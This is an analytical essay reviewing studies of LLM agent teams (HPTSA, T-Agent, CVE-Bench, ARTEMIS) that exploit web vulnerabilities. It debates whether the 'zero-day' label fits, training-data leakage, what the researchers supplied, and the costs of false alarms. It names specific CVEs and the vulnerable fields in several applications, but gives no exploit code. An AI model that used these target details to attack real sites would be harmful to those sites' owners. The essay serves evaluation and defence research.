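Much of the disagreement comes from which single agent the team was compared with. T-Agent's clearest wins were against the Cybench agent and the minimal agent, neither of which has a built-in way to review and change its approach. AutoGPT and CyberEvolver do, and both beat T-Agent without descriptions. Claude Code matched the best planner-led design on Bouchari and colleagues' challenges. A team adds review and replanning, so its advantage should shrink when the single agent already has them.

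On CVE-Bench, with roughly matched token use, T-Agent did better only when the agent had to find the flaw itself. XBOW challenges also require an agent to find the flaw, yet Bouchari and colleagues' planner-led team solved no more of them than the executor alone. One difference is that their team had a single executor following one plan, while T-Agent and CTFSOLVER can try several kinds of attack. The gain in coverage seems to come from trying these alternatives, which adding a planner does not guarantee.

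The result also depends on the measure. The full team that Bouchari and colleagues built did no better than its executor alone in the number of challenges solved at least once, but it had eight more successful runs out of 90, three of them due to the planner. An attacker who can retry unnoticed would care mostly about whether the team ever solves a challenge, while a defender paying for regular tests would also care how often it succeeds. Step limits can mislead in the opposite direction, since T-Agent and the Cybench agent each had 30 steps but one used nearly 30 times as many tokens as the other.

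None of the tests here makes the most useful comparison, which would run T-Agent and a strong general agent such as Claude Code on the corrected CVE-Bench with the same model and number of tokens. T-Agent's results show that its design can beat a simple agent at finding web flaws on a similar budget, but not that it would beat the kind of single agent people now use.

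## Does "zero-day" fit? Two definitions and their defenders

The agents in these tests exploited flaws that nobody had described to them, which the Illinois researchers call zero-days. Whether the term fits depends on who must be unaware of the flaw. In most definitions it is the public or the software's maker, but the researchers say in one place that it is the agent and in another that it is whoever runs the software.

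### What the word usually means

"Zero day" is older than computer security. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, found it in accounts of the Second World War, where it meant the date set for an attack. Software pirates later used it for copies they released on the same day as the official version. It is unclear when people first applied the term to vulnerabilities, or what it originally meant in that context.

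The same two researchers had earlier needed a definition precise enough to search the records of 11 million computers for zero-day attacks. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, treated the date of public disclosure as "day zero". If t_e is the date when attackers first use a flaw and t_0 is the date of its disclosure, a zero-day attack is one in which

t_e < t_0

The definition allows for the maker already knowing of the flaw by then, since outsiders usually cannot establish when it found out. The attack must also be real, so a demonstration written to help the maker does not count. The search found 18 zero-day vulnerabilities, which had been under attack for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

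*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study of more than 200 exploits for the American research organisation RAND, explains the word differently, as the number of days the maker has known about the flaw. The same passage defines a zero-day vulnerability as one with no publicly released patch. These definitions conflict when a maker knows about a flaw but hasn't released a patch. The study's glossary requires both conditions, so the maker must be unaware of the flaw and no patch can have been publicly released.

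Google's threat analysts use the release of a patch as the only cutoff. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) count a flaw as a zero-day if someone maliciously exploited it in the wild before a patch was public. They tracked 90 such flaws in 2025.

Suppose a maker learns of a flaw on day 10, the public learns of it on day 40, and the maker releases a patch on day 50. An attack on day 5 is a zero-day attack under all of these definitions. An attack on day 20 still counts under Bilge and Dumitras's definition and Google's, but not under RAND's glossary, because the maker already knows about the flaw. An attack on day 45 counts only under Google's definition, and an attack on day 60 doesn't count under any of them.

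Official glossaries are vaguer. NIST's definition of *zero day attack* refers to a "previously unknown" vulnerability without specifying who did not know of it. The US Cyberspace Solarium Commission's definition, reproduced in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, uses "unknown or undisclosed", which leaves the same gap. Virginia's state IT agency, VITA, defines *Zero-day (zero-hour) attack or threat* more broadly still, to cover flaws that are unknown to others, undisclosed to the maker, or without a fix. Because any one of these is enough, a flaw everyone has known about for years would qualify if nobody had fixed it.

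"Zero-day" therefore has no single correct definition that the Illinois researchers could have violated. But the more precise definitions all depend on what the software's defenders know or can install, not on what a particular attacker has read.

### The two Illinois definitions

In the abstract of the HPTSA paper, Zhu and colleagues describe zero-day vulnerabilities as those "unknown to the agent ahead of time". In the background section, they define them as vulnerabilities unknown to the deployer of the system, meaning whoever runs the software. They acknowledge that the terms vary between sources, but do not explain how their two definitions relate.

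Neither condition implies the other. If a criminal bought details of an undisclosed flaw and gave them to an agent, the agent would know about the flaw but the deployer would not. In the Illinois experiment, the researchers ran the vulnerable programs themselves and knew what was wrong with each one, but did not tell the agents. So the targets were not zero-days by the definition in the paper's background section.

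Their explanation of why zero-days are dangerous also fits only the definition based on what the deployer knows. They write, citing Bilge and Dumitras, that a deployer cannot prepare defences against such a flaw. That is true of an undisclosed flaw, but a deployer can prepare for a disclosed one even if the agent doesn't know about it.

The deployer's ignorance is a poor test of whether a flaw is a zero-day, because it would include too many flaws. A shop owner who never reads security notices is unaware of almost every published flaw in the shop's software, so those flaws would all count as zero-days for that shop, even if they were old and had patches.

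The paper's definition of a one-day vulnerability has a similar problem. Zhu and colleagues first define it as disclosed but unpatched, then as known to the attacker. All 14 targets meet the first definition, because they had been disclosed and the researchers attacked unpatched copies, but none meets the second in the no-description setting.

The same flaw can therefore be a one-day in one test and a zero-day in another. The flaw in the ticketing system alf.io was a one-day target in the April 2024 study and a zero-day target in the team experiment. Even within the team experiment, the lone agent attacked the 14 flaws with descriptions, as one-days, while HPTSA attacked them without descriptions, as zero-days. The label describes the conditions of the test, but Zhu and colleagues apply it to the flaws themselves when they call their test set a benchmark of "real-world zero-day vulnerabilities".

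If the term is defined by what the agent knows, there is also no fixed date when a flaw stops being a zero-day. A flaw published in February 2024 will always be a zero-day for a model whose training data stops in 2023, even after every copy of the software has been patched, but it might not be one for a model trained on data from 2025.

CVE-Bench, from the same laboratory, uses more careful wording. Zhu and colleagues say that they "simulate the zero-day and one-day scenarios", which they treat as stages in the life of a vulnerability at which attackers know different amounts. They also state that they used publicly available vulnerabilities and exploits. In their results they shorten the phrase to "the zero-day setting", which is reasonable because it still refers to the test. A reader could understand from this paper that the flaws were public and that the researchers had withheld the information.

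### The case for the word

The better defence of the term "zero-day" is that the agents in the HPTSA paper's experiment have to find the flaw without help, which is what matters about a zero-day from the attacker's side. The simplest defence is that researchers may define a term as they like if they tell the reader, but this is less convincing because the paper uses more than one definition.

Publishing a CVE entry does not change the software. If HPTSA had attacked the same version of a program the day before its flaw became public, with the same tools and still no description of the flaw, its chance of success should have been the same. Publication could make a difference only if information from the entry reached the agents through the model's training data, a web search or the experimenters. Without that information, finding a published flaw is the same problem as finding an undisclosed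 one.

There is also a practical reason to name the test after undisclosed flaws. An attacker who knows that a program has a published flaw would normally read its description, and even the lone agent did better with a description than the team did without one. Withholding the description is therefore useful mostly for imitating a situation in which none exists.

Some readers doubt that a flaw can be unknown to a model that has read a lot about flaws of the same type. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on the cryptographer Bruce Schneier's blog, asked "How unknown?" and argued that a model that has seen enough examples of a class can find another by recognising the pattern. The agents probably do work this way, but that doesn't disqualify the flaws as zero-days, because real zero-days are often of old types too. Charrier and colleagues found that SQL and command injection flaws were common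 among the 2025 zero-days in web-facing business appliances.

The defence is weaker as a claim about undisclosed flaws in general. The researchers could choose only flaws that someone had already found and reported, and these are likely to be easier to find than the ones that remain. In RAND's data, exploits lasted 6.9 years on average after initial discovery, but about a quarter lasted less than a year and a half and another quarter more than nine and a half. Many of those exploits were for Windows and Linux, so the figures may not apply to small web applications. But if web flaws vary nearly as much, a catalogue of recently published ones will contain too many easy ones, and HPTSA's 42% would overstate its success on flaws that are still undisclosed.

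In *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2024) accepted the researchers' use of "zero-day" for flaws on which the models were not trained, but pointed out that, contrary to what many readers would infer, the LLMs "aren't finding new vulnerabilities". He then suggested considering what would happen if someone combined such a system with another AI that finds new vulnerabilities in code.

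This correction is useful, but it understates what HPTSA did. The agents had to find each flaw on the site themselves, even though someone else had already discovered it. In the attack on flusity-CMS, the scripting specialist also exploited what may have been a new flaw, an uncatalogued one in the page for creating posts. If nobody had reported it, HPTSA had found a zero-day in the ordinary sense of an undisclosed vulnerability. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether they checked. The behavior may also have been intended, since many publishing systems let administrators put scripts in their posts.

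### The case against it

The objection to "zero-day" is that most readers will think the software's users had no warning. A public warning existed for all 14 targets before the researchers selected them. Anyone running one of these programs could have read the warning and updated the program, restricted access to it or taken it offline.

The difference affects what a site owner should do. Ablon and Bogart explain that attackers need zero-days to get into organisations that install patches diligently, but can attack others through flaws that already have patches. The experiment shows that agents can find some flaws without a description, which suggests that they might find undisclosed ones. But every success the researchers counted was against a flaw that an attentive owner could have known about. A reader who hears that AI agents exploit zero-days may conclude that diligent patching no longer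 helps, which the experiment does not show.

Disclosure also matters to attackers. After the 18 flaws that Bilge and Dumitras identified were disclosed, the number of attacks exploiting them rose by up to five orders of magnitude. An owner faces a few well-informed attackers before disclosure and potentially a great many afterwards, and using "zero-day" for both periods hides that difference.

Defining "zero-day" inside the paper does not prevent the misunderstanding, because people see the title without the definition. The news report and the 2026 survey, for example, wrongly described public flaws as unknown ones.

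The argument in the comments under Schneier's post is typical. SHL objected that a zero-day is a flaw someone has discovered but the maker and the wider public do not know about, and insisted that security professionals recognise only this original meaning. Winter replied that the researchers had defined the term in their abstract and that using any other sense to discuss their work would be confusing. noname sided with SHL and quoted RAND's explanation that the term refers to the number of days the maker has known about the flaw. PHP thought that a flaw remains a zero-day until there is a patch. Robinson said that the earliest academic definition he could find was Bilge and Dumitras's, and concluded that the field had no consensus.

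SHL was wrong that the term has only one meaning, and its original meaning is unclear. The passage that noname quoted as an authority comes directly after a different definition, based on patches. Winter's reply does not justify the paper's usage either, because it depends on the researchers having defined the term "rigorously", and the published version gives two incompatible definitions. The lack of consensus does not make every use equally good. The established definitions differ on the period between a maker's discovery of a flaw and the release of a patch, but under all the precise ones, a flaw with a public entry and a public patch is no longer a zero-day.

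A commenter called loon asked what material difference it makes whether the maker is unaware of a flaw or knows about it and has done nothing. It makes very little difference to someone running the software. That is a good argument against defining a zero-day by how long the maker has known, but not against defining it by public disclosure, since disclosure lets users protect themselves even if the maker does nothing.

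Most of these commenters were anonymous, so the thread illustrates the dispute but doesn't measure professional opinion. Rohlf, a named critic, had already stressed that the flaws in the April study were public, although that study had called them one-days.

### One flaw under each definition

Whether the gallery flaw in flusity-CMS, one of HPTSA's successes, counts as a zero-day depends on the definition. The flaw is in the field for a gallery's name. Its CVE record, which MITRE issued, gives a publication date of 18 March 2024 and quotes the person who reported the flaw as saying that development of the program had stopped in February.

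A public warning appeared even earlier. MITRE's *CVE-2024-26491* (2024) describes a scripting flaw in the same field of version 2.33, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-26491* (2024) dates that entry to 22 February, 25 days before the entry the researchers list. The two entries probably describe the same flaw, found by different people.

It is unclear what the maker knew. The March record links to an advisory that appears to be in the finder's copy of the code, not the maker's, and does not show whether anyone told the maker. Positive Technologies' *PT-2024-22025 · Unknown · Flusity-Cms* (2024), an entry in a security company's database, lists no fixed version and recommends restricting access to the vulnerable file until there is one.

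The research team deployed the software in the experiment and knew of the flaw. The model was the only party that may not have known. Both entries appeared after the model's stated cutoff, although another scripting flaw in flusity, recorded in GitHub's *GHSA-h2q3-xfj7-f8w8* (2023), was public before the cutoff.

The table compares the experiment with a hypothetical attack on 21 February 2024, the day before the earlier entry appeared. In that attack, a criminal uses HPTSA against a stranger's website, and the software's maker, the site's owner and the public do not yet know of the flaw.

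| Source of the definition | Condition | Criminal attack on 21 February | Illinois experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilge and Dumitras | Real attack before public disclosure | Yes | No |
| Ablon and Bogart, glossary | Maker unaware and no public patch | Yes | Only if the maker had missed the public entries |
| Charrier and colleagues | Malicious attack before a public patch | Yes | No, because the attack was not malicious |
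| VITA | Unknown to others, undisclosed to the maker, or without a fix | Yes | Yes, because no fix is known |
| Zhu and colleagues, background section | Unknown to the deployer | Yes | No |
| Zhu and colleagues, abstract | Unknown to the agent | Yes | Yes, if the model had not learned of it |

Everyone would call the February attack a zero-day. For the agents, the experiment was the same task, so the researchers' use of the word is understandable. But the position of the software's defenders had changed in between, and the usual definitions depend on that position.

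Because the gallery flaw has no patch, a criminal's attack on a real flusity site through it today could still count as a zero-day by Google's definition, more than two years after the first public warning. RAND's Ablon and Bogart classify flaws differently. They call a flaw "immortal" if the public does not know of it and nobody maintains the product any more, and "dead" once it is publicly known. The gallery flaw is therefore dead, although it may never have a patch. They also caution that dividing flaws into living and dead can be too simple, as this case shows. It is safer, then, to object that the targets had public warnings than that they all had patches.

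### Other names for the test

According to TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability*, a zero-day becomes an "n-day" or "one-day" vulnerability once it is public. "N-day" would be correct for all 14 targets, but on its own it would mislead readers in the opposite direction, because they would probably assume that the agents had used the published information, when the point of the experiment was that they had not.

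"Simulated zero-day", based on the wording in the CVE-Bench paper, is short and makes clear that the flaws were not really undisclosed. It is probably the best choice for a title. But it omits what the simulation involved, so two studies could use the term for quite different tests, such as one that lets agents search the web and one that does not.

"Post-cutoff, no description" is clumsier than "zero-day" but more informative, because readers can check both when the flaw was published and what the experimenters told the agent. Keeping the two conditions separate is useful because a flaw can be published before the cutoff and still be missing from the agent's instructions. The label implies nothing about whether the maker or the public knew of the flaw, or whether a patch was available. It also does not guarantee that the agent knew nothing about the flaw, since a stated cutoff can be wrong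 and instructions can contain hints.

Instead of using any of these labels, it would be better to tell a general reader that teams of agents can find and exploit some published web vulnerabilities without being told what they are. Writers could then reserve "zero-day" for flaws that were undisclosed when the agents found them, which may include the one on flusity's post page.

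## What the agents and the experimenters knew about the targets

HPTSA's 42% result is evidence about undisclosed vulnerabilities only if the agents had no more help than an attacker would have had before disclosure. Extra help could have come from the model's training data, from the web during a run, or from the researchers, who knew the flaw in every target.

### What GPT-4 could have learned in training

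The Illinois group's June 2024 preprint lists the model as gpt-4-0125-preview and gives December 2023 as the end of its training data, "according to OpenAI". The catalogue entries for the 14 targets date from 1 February to 24 May 2024, so the earliest came a month or two after the stated cutoff, which is a thin margin if that date is unreliable.

Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call stated training cutoffs "more of a guideline than a guarantee". Their paper covers tests in which a model predicts events that have already happened, which raise the same difficulty. One version of GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, and its answers denied any knowledge of later events. When its instructions gave the cutoff as November, it correctly dated a meeting between the American and Chinese presidents to 15 November. It may have guessed,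 because press reports in October had discussed a visit. A stated cutoff may also cover only the main body of training text, not the user feedback a developer collects afterwards.

A model's knowledge can also end well before the stated date. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and Weller, 2024) found that effective cutoffs often differ drastically from reported ones, partly because new collections of web pages contain a lot of old material. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B had reliable knowledge only up to September 2023, although its declared cutoff was July 2024. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) reported that Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, more than two years before its stated cutoff. If HPTSA's model was like these, it had even less knowledge of recent software than the December date suggests.

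Paleka and colleagues offer a model's release date as a firmer limit, because the model cannot have learned anything from after that date if the developer leaves its weights unchanged. The date in the name gpt-4-0125-preview is 25 January 2024, a week before the first of the 14 entries appeared, so none of them can have been in the training data, even if the December cutoff was inexact. The model could still have seen an earlier trace, such as a finder's own report, a fix in the public code, or a similar flaw in the same program.

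### A login page with a history

One target had many earlier traces. Zhu and colleagues list it as an SQL injection flaw in a login page from SourceCodester, a site that distributes free programs. The program is Loan Management System 1.0, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-31678* (2024) places the flaw in the password field.

INCIBE's *CVE-2022-37138* (2022) describes an SQL injection flaw on the login page of the same product and version, but in the username field. GCVE (2023) has another entry for the username field, which lists an exploit as already public. nu11secur1ty's *Copyright Loan Management System 2024 1.0 SQL Injection* (2024) describes the password flaw and links to the same download page as the 2022 entry.

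| Date | Event | Vulnerable field |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2022 | CVE-2022-37138 published | Username |
| 7 January 2023 | CVE-2022-2666 published | Username |
| December 2023 | Stated end of the model's training data | |
| 13 January 2024 | nu11secur1ty's report posted | Password |
| 25 January 2024 | Date in the model's name | |
| 11 April 2024 | CVE-2024-31678, the listed target, published | Password |

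The model is very unlikely to have been trained on the January report, which appeared after the stated cutoff and only 12 days before the date in the model's name. It could have been trained on the two older entries. If it had learned from either one which page to attack and how, it would have needed only to try the other field. The label "post-cutoff" is therefore correct for this target's catalogue entry but misleading about the page, which the older entries had already identified as vulnerable.

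It is less clear that such a memory would have mattered. A login page is the first thing an agent sees, and HPTSA's SQL specialist attacked the one on flusity-CMS in all three of its runs, although nothing suggested that the page was vulnerable. An agent with no memory of Loan Management System would probably have attacked its login page too. Zhu and colleagues do not say whether the team exploited Loan Management System.

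The flusity gallery flaw is a milder case. Another scripting flaw in the program was public before the cutoff, but the entries for the gallery itself came after the model's release.

Asking the model what it remembers would not reliably show whether it had learned about a flaw. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* found that GPT-5 answered 76% of a set of factual questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the answers. Among facts from the period its knowledge covered, it correctly answered about 75% of those it said it did not know. A model can therefore deny knowing about a flaw and still use what it learned.

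The team's failures are more informative about leakage. HPTSA could not find the vulnerable address in alf.io or the vulnerable page in the Employee Task Management System, though the catalogue entries give both. If the model had memorised the entries, or the agents had looked them up, these two should have been among the easier targets. These failures do not rule out leakage for the other 12, but they make widespread leakage hard to believe.

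### How the test sets age

The release-date argument applies only to the original experiment. Zhu and colleagues ran CVE-Bench on a version of GPT-4o dated 20 November 2024, five months after the last of the benchmark's 40 entries appeared. The entries were probably missing from the training data, but the only evidence for this is the stated cutoff of October 2023 for an earlier version of GPT-4o. Two of the 40 targets have identifiers from 2023, although their entries appeared in May 2024, which suggests that someone had reported those flaws months earlier.

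For newer models, even the stated training cutoff no longer rules out exposure to the targets. *Test of Time* (2025), a study of how to detect leaked test questions, lists the stated cutoffs of eight models, and five of them fall after the last of HPTSA's targets. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, has a cutoff of June 2024, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash has one of January 2025. Models released in 2026 may have been trained on far more material about the flaws, as well as discussions of the benchmarks and the CVE-Bench data and code that the Illinois group published.

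When GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench without vulnerability descriptions in February 2026, the vulnerabilities had been public for about 20 months. The score is "zero-day" only in the sense that the instructions didn't describe the flaws, and the model may have already read about them.

A model that may have seen the vulnerabilities in training does not always score higher. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, almost a year after the last of HPTSA's 14 entries, and the team did no better with o3 than with GPT-4. o3 may not have seen the entries, or may have seen them but been unable to recall them, or its tendency to copy commands from the reference documents may have lowered its score. Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether o3 had seen the entries, and they still call the benchmark zero-day when they test o3 on it.

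As a benchmark ages, comparisons between two scaffolds should remain more reliable than absolute scores, because both scaffolds use the same model with the same training data. Leakage can still distort these comparisons, though. In the 2026 rerun of CVE-Bench, T-Agent's lead over a minimal agent largely disappeared when both had a description of the flaw. An entry memorized in training works like such a description, so leakage could make a team look less useful than it would be against a flaw that was not in the model's training data.

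Telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not stop it from using that knowledge. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* reports that when GPT-5 was asked to answer as of a past date, the share of facts it claimed to know dropped from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed.

The dependable remedy is to replace the targets with flaws published after each new model's release. Each CVE-Bench target took 5 to 24 hours of work, so a new set of 40 would take between 200 and 960 hours, and it would start to become outdated with the next model. A smaller set would take less work but give less precise results.

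### What the researchers supplied

Every HPTSA target contained a flaw that the researchers had exploited by hand. An agent that is given a website and told to exploit it has some reason to think that an exploitable flaw exists. Paleka and colleagues describe a similar problem in forecasting tests, which they call logical leakage. If a time traveller from 2035 asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, and can already mark the reply, the answer must be yes, because no one in 2035 could yet know that it was no.

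This matters less for hacking than for forecasting. Knowing that a site has a flaw does not reveal where it is, and a professional tester gets much the same brief. The hint may keep an agent working when it would otherwise have given up, but the agent still has to work out the attack itself.

Four of the 14 targets were also familiar to the researchers from the April study: flusity's menu flaw, alf.io, the accounting program LedgerSMB and a program called Travel Journal. Fang and colleagues had found that the lone agent could exploit all four when given a description. They had also watched it get stuck on the flusity flaw without one, which helped prompt the team design. Success on that flaw is therefore weaker evidence than success on a target that played no part in the design. Of the other three, the team failed to exploit alf.io, and the results for LedgerSMB and Travel Journal are unpublished.

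Nine of the 14 flaws belonged to a class for which the team had a specialist. This raises a similar suspicion, that the researchers chose the specialists to fit the test. But those classes are among the most common on the web, and anyone building such a team would probably have picked them. The team also had a template injection specialist, though none of the 14 flaws was of that type, which suggests that the researchers did not choose specialists to fit the test. They may have included it because the April set had a template injection flaw, in a program called Peering Manager.

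The sentence about reference documents is more worrying. Zhu and colleagues write that they searched the web for documents relevant to "the specific vulnerability at hand". This could mean the individual flaw in each target, in which case the agents may have been reading something close to an answer, or it could mean the class of flaw, in which case they were reading general material about how such flaws work.

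The published list makes the second meaning more likely. It includes *SQL Injection Attacks and Defense* from 2009, *Web Hacking 101* from 2015 and several conference talks. None of the titles mentions a target, and every item with a publication date is older than the flaws. The researchers also count documents by agent, not by target. But the list is incomplete, and the researchers probably already had the targets when they chose the documents. They list 19 May 2024 as the access date for several of them, four days after the newest entry in the preprint's set. Someone who knows that a flaw involves request forgery through an administration page may unintentionally choose a different introduction to request forgery than someone who doesn't.

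The written instructions are harder to assess because the researchers have not released them. They adapted the instructions to each target to give the agents necessary information, "such as a user account". The instructions may also have included other information, and even a small addition could narrow the search considerably. For example, telling an agent which part of a large program it is looking at would leave the planner much less to work out.

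The account alone helped the agents a lot on flusity. All the successful attacks in the published trace started from the administration page, which the agents reached by logging in with credentials the researchers gave them. An outside attacker would seldom have such credentials.

Anyone can install an open-source program such as flusity on a private machine, log in as its administrator, look for flaws and use any they find against other people's sites. Giving the agents an account is therefore realistic for research into an open-source program, but not for a break-in at one particular site.

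CVE-Bench gives more detail about what its agents received, because it prints sample instructions. The agents had the list of eight acceptable outcomes, the administrator's username, the name of the database table to steal and, in some tasks, an ordinary account. AutoGPT could also check with the test's own server whether an exploit had succeeded. Its instructions were to stop only when the server confirmed success, so it never had to judge for itself whether it had broken in.

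### Does Rohlf's objection carry over?

Chris Rohlf objected to the April 2024 study mainly because its lone agent had a web search tool. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the vulnerabilities, most only a few lines long and all linked from the US government's vulnerability database. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 was probably fetching and adapting other people's exploits, which made it an intelligent scanner and crawler but not an autonomous hacker.

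He tested GPT-4 on one case, giving it only the catalogue description of a flaw in the container program runc. GPT-4 failed because the description omitted a detail that the public exploits contain. One failed attempt with a chatbot does not show how the Illinois agent succeeded, but Fang and colleagues published no traces that would rule out his explanation.

Rohlf's objection also suggests another explanation for why the April agent did far worse without descriptions. Fang and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of finding a flaw. If he is right, the description may have helped partly by telling the agent what to search for.

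The objection does not apply to HPTSA in this form. Zhu and colleagues say they "manually ensured" that the agents did not look for the vulnerabilities with search engines or by other means, but they do not explain how. The agents had a browser and a terminal, so the researchers may have blocked access to the web, or read the traces afterwards and discarded runs in which an agent looked up a vulnerability. The agents' failure on alf.io again suggests that the ban worked. Rohlf had noted that exploiting this flaw seemed to take a single request to the right address, and any agent that looked up the entry would have found that address.

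The lone agent that HPTSA was measured against had a description of each vulnerability and exploited 11 of the 14 targets, which Zhu and colleagues treat as an upper bound. They do not say whether this agent kept the web search tool it had in April. If it did, public exploits may have raised its score, in which case HPTSA came closer to what GPT-4 could do with a description alone than the published ratio of 1.8 implies.

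Rohlf objected that nobody could verify the April results without the prompts, code or outputs. His objection applies fully to HPTSA, because the group withheld its prompts and code again. His broader claim, that there was little evidence of models writing exploits without public examples, is no longer true. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan reported in January 2026 that two agents had written working exploits for an undisclosed flaw in QuickJS, a program that runs JavaScript. No public exploit existed, so the agents read the source code and used trial and error. They solved most versions of the task in under an hour. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview built eight working exploits from 18 recent Firefox security patches without human help.

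Heelan's agents started with a flaw to exploit, and Anthropic's model started with patches, which show where the code used to be wrong. Both results counter Rohlf's doubts about writing exploits, but neither involved searching a web application for a flaw. HPTSA's agents also had to work out where on a site to look.

### Sites with no known flaw

Every site in HPTSA and CVE-Bench had a known flaw. Their scores therefore measure how often the agents succeed when there is a flaw to find, but not how much effort they would waste or how many false alarms they would raise on a site without one.

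The closest thing to such a test is in the Illinois group's first hacking paper, which used an earlier single agent. *No, LLM Agents Cannot Autonomously "Hack" Websites* (Rohlf, 2024) quotes the passage describing it. The researchers picked about 50 live websites that looked old and poorly maintained, and the agent found one cross-site scripting flaw. The same agent had exploited 73.3% of the flaws on practice sites.

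The agent found a flaw in one of 50 sites, or 2%, with an exact 95% interval from about 0.05% to 11%. The result is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the other sites had flaws that the agent missed. Rohlf adds that the flaw was not exploitable, but in the passage he quotes, the researchers wrote only that they found no concrete harm because the site recorded no personal information.

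The effect on cost is easier to work out. Let C be the cost of attacking one site and f the share of sites that contain a flaw of the kind tested. Let s be the chance of exploiting such a flaw, a the average number of false alarms per site, and V the cost of checking one. The cost of each genuine find, leaving aside the time needed to confirm it, is then

(C + aV) / (fs)

Five HPTSA runs on a site cost about $22, and the team succeeded on six of 14 targets. If every site has a flaw, as in the experiment, and there are no false alarms, each breached site costs $51. If only one site in ten has such a flaw, the cost per breached site is $512. If each site also produces one false alarm that takes an expert half an hour to dismiss, at the $50 an hour that Zhu and colleagues assume, that cost rises to about $1,100. The one-in-ten share and the false-alarm rate are invented for illustration, because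 the experiment measured neither.

A human tester would also waste time on sites with no vulnerabilities, so a low share of vulnerable sites does not by itself make the agents worse value than a human, but false alarms could. In the experiment, people who knew the answer read every trace and decided which attacks had worked. The request forgery specialist built three attacks on flusity, and only the first succeeded. The trace does not show whether the agent detected that the other two had failed. Someone using HPTSA on an unfamiliar program might have received three reports and had to test them all.

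### Flaws that were not on the list

The agents came closest to discovery when they exploited a flaw that the researchers had not chosen. HPTSA exploited one in flusity's page for creating posts, and AutoGPT exploited one in a payroll program in CVE-Bench. Neither paper reports checking whether the flaw was new.

The flaw listed for the payroll program, itsourcecode's Payroll Management System 1.0, is an SQL injection through an ID on an inner page, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-37831* (2024). AutoGPT instead got in through the username field of the login form. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-8081* (2024), published on 22 August 2024, describes an SQL injection through the username in the same version of the program. It names a different file from the one AutoGPT attacked, but login forms often pass their data to a second file, so this is probably the flaw AutoGPT exploited.

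AutoGPT ran on a model dated 20 November 2024, so its attack came at least three months after that entry. The flaw was probably already public by then, although the agent may have found it independently. An older entry from April 2022, INCIBE's *CVE-2022-28468* (2022), reports a username injection in a "Payroll Management System v1.0". The name is common and INCIBE lists a different supplier, so this may be a different program.

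The CVE-Bench paper is also inconsistent about whether AutoGPT had a description of the vulnerability during the payroll attack. Its results section uses the attack to illustrate what AutoGPT could do without a description, but the detailed account places it in the with-description setting. In that setting, AutoGPT would have known that the program had an SQL injection flaw on another page, which may have encouraged it to try the same type of attack on the login form.

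CVE-Bench gives credit for such finds, but the HPTSA experiment presumably did not, because Zhu and colleagues checked for the listed vulnerabilities. If other runs also ended with an unlisted flaw, the team's 42% understates how often it found some way to attack a site. Checking the unlisted flaws against the catalogue and reporting any new ones to the software's makers would have taken little work compared with building the test, and might have produced direct evidence that the team could discover new vulnerabilities.

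### A search without an answer key

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI systems on a university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The university already scanned for vulnerabilities every month. Nobody had planted flaws or prepared a list of them, so the researchers did not know in advance what there was to find. They worked with the university's IT staff to assess and patch what the participants reported.

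Their own system, ARTEMIS, is a planner-led team. A supervisor keeps a list of tasks, launches agents to carry them out, and writes specialised instructions for each agent as needed. A separate module tries to reproduce each finding before the team submits it. Up to eight agents worked at once. The researchers tested one version that used GPT-5 throughout and another that used several models for the supervisor and Claude Sonnet 4 for the other agents. They scored the first ten hours of each run, to match the time they had asked the professionals to work, and gave more points for severe and technically difficult findings.

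The counts of valid findings below come from the published percentages.

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 25.4 to 111.4 each |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 38.6 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 4 | 19.4 |

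The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one professional. False alarms made up 18% of its submissions and 45% of the GPT-5 version's, compared with 3% for the professionals. Both versions had the module for filtering out false alarms. HPTSA has no equivalent, so there is little reason to expect it to do better on unfamiliar sites.

With GPT-5, the team found two more valid weaknesses than either of the single agents, CyAgent and OpenAI's Codex, but also raised more false alarms. It worked for the full ten hours, while Codex ended its own run in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of teamwork from that of working longer. On Cybench's hacking puzzles, which are short and have a definite answer, ARTEMIS scored 48.6% and CyAgent 45.9% with the same model. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to chance.

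Throughout, one of the researchers followed the agents' actions and could end the session, and a member of the IT department monitored the network. They were there to prevent damage, so the study supports the claim that the agents can find weaknesses without hints, but not that such a system can be left unattended.

A valid finding in this study was a weakness in the university's network, which could be a careless setting or a published flaw in a program that nobody had updated. The network's owner, rather than a software maker, confirmed the findings. The study is closer to a real search than HPTSA's because nobody could choose the tools or documents to suit a known answer, but it is no closer to showing that a team can find flaws that nobody knew about.

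There was no complete list of the network's vulnerabilities. The professionals found 49 different ones between them, most of which were each found by only one or two people, so there were probably others that everyone missed. Lin and colleagues could count false alarms, but they could not calculate what share of the vulnerabilities ARTEMIS had found, as was possible with HPTSA's 14 prepared targets.
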